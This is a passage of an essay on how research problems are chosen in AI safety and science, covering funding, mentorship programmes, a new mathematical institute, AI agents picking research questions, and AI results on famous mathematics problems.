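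A reader who does technical safety research at a university objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of AI safety organisations, missing many people who do the same work in university departments, in Chinese institutes, or at companies that don't use the label. McAleese agreed. Another reader, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought the count was too high for broad groups like his own, where perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed work on the governance of very powerful AI. The first reader expected that the count had missed more people than it had wrongly included, which seems likely.

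Funding has grown faster than staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of these grants cover several years, so the field's annual spending has grown more slowly than these commitments, but its organisations can afford to hire.

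Informal coordination also had problems. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts because so many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. The experts disagreed on important questions more than an outsider might have guessed, though McLean chose them partly for their diversity of opinion, so they may disagree more than the field does. Some complained that the field was too insular and had too little independent thought. A newcomer who learned about the field from one group's conversations could easily have mistaken that group's opinions for everyone's.

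### Mentors and first projects

Many newcomers enter AI safety through fellowships, where they work under an experienced researcher for a few months. One of the best-known programmes, MATS (2026), has trained over 630 researchers. That is about as many as McAleese counted in all of technical AI safety, though some MATS fellows later went into other work.

MATS mentors differ in how much choice they give fellows. One tells applicants not to expect to work on their own research idea, and offers a list of projects that fellows can help refine. Another stream assigns the direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. A mentor for MATS in London lets fellows try several of the mentor's problems before settling on one. In another stream, mentors present projects in the first week and agree on one with each fellow by the end of the second. They consider relevance to AI safety, interest, expertise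 and feasibility, which ideally means that the project can lead to a paper at a machine learning conference.

There are good reasons for mentors to choose newcomers' projects. A mentor knows which problems other groups are already working on, and a fellow with three months can't spend two of them looking for a question. But the mentor's preferences spread with each new group. A mentor who takes four fellows twice a year for five years will have chosen the first projects of 40 people, in a field with about 600 technical staff. If the goal is a conference paper, the project will also tend to fit in one.

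The job market encourages newcomers to go along with this. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 people who hire, lead or fund AI safety teams. To judge candidates, they relied most on having worked with them or on an endorsement from a researcher they trusted, and technical teams mainly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. A newcomer who spends her fellowship on a problem that no senior researcher cares about will find it harder to get an endorsement or a job. MATS thinks the field might gain more from people who set new agendas, and it has started a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers who want to pursue an ambitious agenda.

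The interviewees also said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had money. MATS presents these findings as impressions from interviews. It is a training programme that depends on donations, so it benefits if funders believe that training matters. But the reported shortage of mentors is more credible because it is an awkward finding for a programme that sends more juniors into the field.

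### What funders ask for

Coefficient Giving now makes larger grants and approves them faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, the alignment organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads, which is several times the total of the Alignment Project's 60 grants. Coefficient Giving argues that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use money well.

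If that forecast is right, a slow and careful committee could easily do more harm than a few bad grants. But a faster process leaves fewer people to check each decision. At the security workshop that Irregular and RAND organised, 14 people rated the projects, and one person's rating could still move a project several places. If only two people decide and they share a blind spot, nobody is there to correct it. More donors may not help, because they often rely on the same advice. Coefficient Giving, a funder, reports in its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, and that most of the money is held up by the tiny number of advisers.

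Funders also lack projects to choose from. Coefficient Giving says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want, such as policy advice in neglected countries. In 2026 it therefore launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new organisations. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and argues that nobody in AI is yet responsible for some equally basic problems.

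Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million from Coefficient Giving to develop an idea and $2–20 million to launch an organisation, and outstanding teams can get from $20 million to more than $200 million, according to the funder's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Coefficient Giving has also published a list of ideas, each of which has a grantmaker who wants to fund it. It says in *Build something important* that the list is far from complete and that it welcomes other proposals.

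Founders will probably still favour the list. Suppose a founder thinks a listed idea has a 20% chance of funding and her own idea has a 5% chance. Proposing her own idea would do more good, on average, only if it were more than four times as valuable. The invitation to propose anything doesn't change this unless she believes the chances are similar. The list also leaves founders to coordinate with other teams, because it may include problems that several teams are already working on. Coefficient Giving advises founders to talk to those teams first, and some founders may end up joining one.

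### An institute for mathematicians

A famous person can also attract newcomers to a problem. In July 2026, the Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, a top honour in mathematics, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told a reporter that he was using the publicity to direct as many people as he could into AI safety. According to Jackson's German newspaper interview, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Tsimerman instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in September with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. Coefficient Giving approved the institute's first $10 million in funding 12 days after their first conversation.

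MAISI plans to develop precise, reusable methods for quantifying AI risks. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco area for a semester to work with developers of the most advanced models. The first semester starts in January 2027. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the target is 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027.

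These numbers are large for this part of the field. McAleese's list has only four active groups in theoretical research or agent foundations (the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals), with 12 full-time-equivalent staff between them, though some mathematicians work in groups he lists under other categories. MAISI could therefore more than double the number of theorists within a year, and two founders and a few grantmakers will have made most of that decision. No survey had put theory first, and one branch of deep-learning theory came last in the expert survey of 105 research areas.

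MAISI solves a problem that mathematicians had complained about. In the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* (2025), the organisers of an earlier research programme wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way in. They planned to help by working out guiding questions with experts. Thirty mathematicians who spend a semester with engineers may find better questions than either group would have found alone. That will depend on how freely MAISI lets them drop questions that turn out to matter only to mathematicians.

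### AI agents as research labour

Most AI agents that do research get their tasks from people. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, the research tasks its staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

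Such differences can influence which projects people choose. If attempts are independent, an agent needs on average about 1.3 attempts to complete a task with a 79% success rate and four to complete one with a 25% rate. A researcher with two equally good ideas will tend to pick the one that consists mostly of work agents do well. Over many projects, a field could drift towards such work without anyone deciding that it matters more.

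In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) looked at which research questions agents choose when they have more freedom. He gave an AI agent long instructions and up to 12 hours on a laptop to find a question, do the research and write a paper. A second model criticised the agent's five best questions, and a third reviewed the draft. People gave no advice on the research during the runs.

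Before the main experiment, Fujimura ran 13 trials and revised the instructions between them. One or two sentences about the research area seemed to make most of the difference.

| Research area in the instructions | What the agent chose to study |
|---|---|
| None | A probability puzzle about shared birthdays |
| Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Errors in the editing tools of AI coding agents |
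| Computer science, for people in the field | Savings from storing the results of computing steps |
| Problems of society, using open data | Monitoring of long-lasting chemicals in drinking water |

The model and other instructions also changed between some of these trials, so the comparison isn't controlled. The last two rows used the same model, though, and 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned society after the area changed. In one of the computer science trials, almost half of the candidates were about storage, caching or compression. The instructions had placed these limits on the agent itself, so it seems to have looked for research topics in its own working conditions.

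For the five main runs, Fujimura asked for research that applied a new technology to a societal problem. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions on subjects from health to cultural heritage. But in four of the five runs, they chose to study AlphaEarth, a set of numerical summaries of satellite images, and two of those four runs used the same inventory of American wetlands. The agents in each run could not see the other runs. In every run, they had listed six or seven technologies, including AlphaEarth. If they had picked from these lists at random, they would have chosen AlphaEarth in four or more runs only about once in 300 experiments.

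Fujimura attributes this partly to his own procedure, which required recent technology, public data and answers that the agent could check. AlphaEarth is one of the few resources that meet all three conditions. The same model also wrote all five papers. The agents made the same choice because they had the same training and instructions, and none of them knew what the others had done. This herding differs from that in Kleinberg and Oren's model, where researchers crowd together for credit, because the agents had no careers to advance.

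AI agents' tendency to choose the same topics should be easier to correct than human ambition. A sentence or two seems to be enough to tell each agent what the others have chosen, or to give each a different area. But thousands of people who each start an agent with similar instructions won't see one another's choices. Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cite evidence that leading models from four companies tend to make the same errors in chemistry and physics, probably because they learned from similar data.

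The papers were competent but not very original. Two AI reviewers from other companies gave them novelty scores averaging 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5, and in 19 of 20 reviews they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The critic improved the way the agent measured every question it chose, but never changed its choice of question. Five runs of one system are a small sample, and Fujimura decided to count the first after seeing its result. He disclosed this and reported every run.

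Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar weaknesses in more ordinary work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious fault in a system that has to choose between research ideas.

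### Scientists who use AI

People who use AI as a tool also seem to concentrate in areas with plenty of data. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, excluding computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project more than a year earlier.

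Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They compared random batches of papers that used AI with batches of papers that didn't, and found that the AI batches were spread over a 4.63% smaller range. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, which makes it easier for two teams to do overlapping work without noticing.

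The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't. Hao and colleagues describe it as a shrinking of the topics that scientists study, but AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole can't have narrowed by nearly that much. The figure is better read as a warning about what could happen if most papers used AI in the same way.

The cause is also uncertain. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was strongly related to how much data was available on a topic, but almost unrelated to the topic's funding or earlier impact. AI may draw scientists towards topics with more data, or scientists who already work on such topics may find AI more useful. Most of the evidence comes from older methods that needed large data sets. A chatbot that helps a historian of the Earth's climate read scattered reports might have the opposite effect. Hao and colleagues got similar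 results for the years since 2023, but call them preliminary. James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, also worked on the two studies of crowded fields, so the three papers aren't fully independent evidence.

The career benefits give each scientist a reason to use AI even if the field would be better off with more variety. AI may not have caused all of these benefits, since scientists who were already productive may have adopted it sooner. The benefits remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but this comparison can't account for differences in ambition or skill that hadn't yet shown up in their publications.

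### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of whether cheap research labour goes to important problems, because mathematicians publish their open problems and computers can check many of the proofs. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

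By that measure, AI has been used from the start on the problems that mathematicians talk about most. Mathematicians had named those problems in their papers long before any company had a model to advertise, and an answer can be useful however somebody finds it. They sometimes prove results by assuming that a famous conjecture is true. A proof of the conjecture establishes those results, and a counterexample saves people from years of work on something false.

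In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Their argument helps explain why mathematicians valued such problems. People who tried to prove Fermat's last theorem developed much of modern number theory on the way. If an AI system goes directly to a proof that few people understand, mathematicians get the answer without most of what they used to learn from looking for it.

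Each side has something to gain, since a company gets more publicity from a famous conjecture than from explaining an old proof well, and the medallists made their names by solving hard problems. But mathematicians who hadn't won medals had made a similar point. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a report from a July 2026 conference, even those who thought AI might overtake them at everything denied that mathematics would then be "solved". Many of the more than 20 interviewed expected AI to help with their own work, at least for a while. Tsimerman was more pessimistic and expected AI to become much better than people at what professional mathematicians do.

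The count and the objection are compatible. The count shows that AI labour reached the famous problems, but not whether those were the best ones to work on, since problems were listed because they were famous. If the medallists are right about the goal, mathematics now most needs people who can explain the new proofs and ask what follows from them. Companies have less reason to pay for that work. STOC does at least require a human author to give a talk explaining each paper as a condition of publication.

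### Is judgement about problems becoming scarce?

If AI makes research quicker to carry out, choosing what to work on takes up a larger share of the job. Suppose a researcher spends one day choosing a project and nine days doing it. If AI cuts the nine days to 0.9, the whole project takes 1.9 days, and choosing it takes more than half of that. However fast the AI gets, she can't finish more than one project a day unless she also chooses faster.

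The same numbers support the opposite conclusion. If she has ten ideas and only one is any good, trying them all used to take 90 days, so it was worth choosing carefully. Now it takes nine days, so she may as well try them all. This works when she can easily tell which idea succeeded, as with a proof that a computer can check, but it works badly for a question such as whether an AI system is honest, where ten quick studies may produce ten plausible answers. Good judgement should therefore become most valuable in subjects where results are hard to check, including many in AI safety.

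People who hire researchers told MATS that research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities, is perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. But this was a forecast, and the same organisations were still mainly hiring people to extend existing agendas. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 predictions had held up, the interviewer said he hadn't formally checked.

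The evidence from AI systems so far supports the same conclusion. Fujimura thinks his system is weakest at choosing questions that matter and whose answers the design doesn't already settle. He also cites a large study in which experts judged research ideas from language models to be more novel than those of human experts. When researchers carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared. The experts hadn't been able to tell in advance that the models' ideas only looked better, so the result also casts doubt on human judgement. AI may also get better at choosing problems. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on longer tasks in seven months, and nobody has shown that taste is a different kind of skill that training can't improve.

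A shortage of judgement could also get worse because AI is taking over the routine problems through which researchers have usually learned which problems are worth doing. MATS's interviewees reported that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments in which students learned to program with or without a language model. On average, using the model made no difference to what they learned. But students who asked it for solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. The experiments tested only programming, and learning to choose research problems may take much longer than a programming course lasts.
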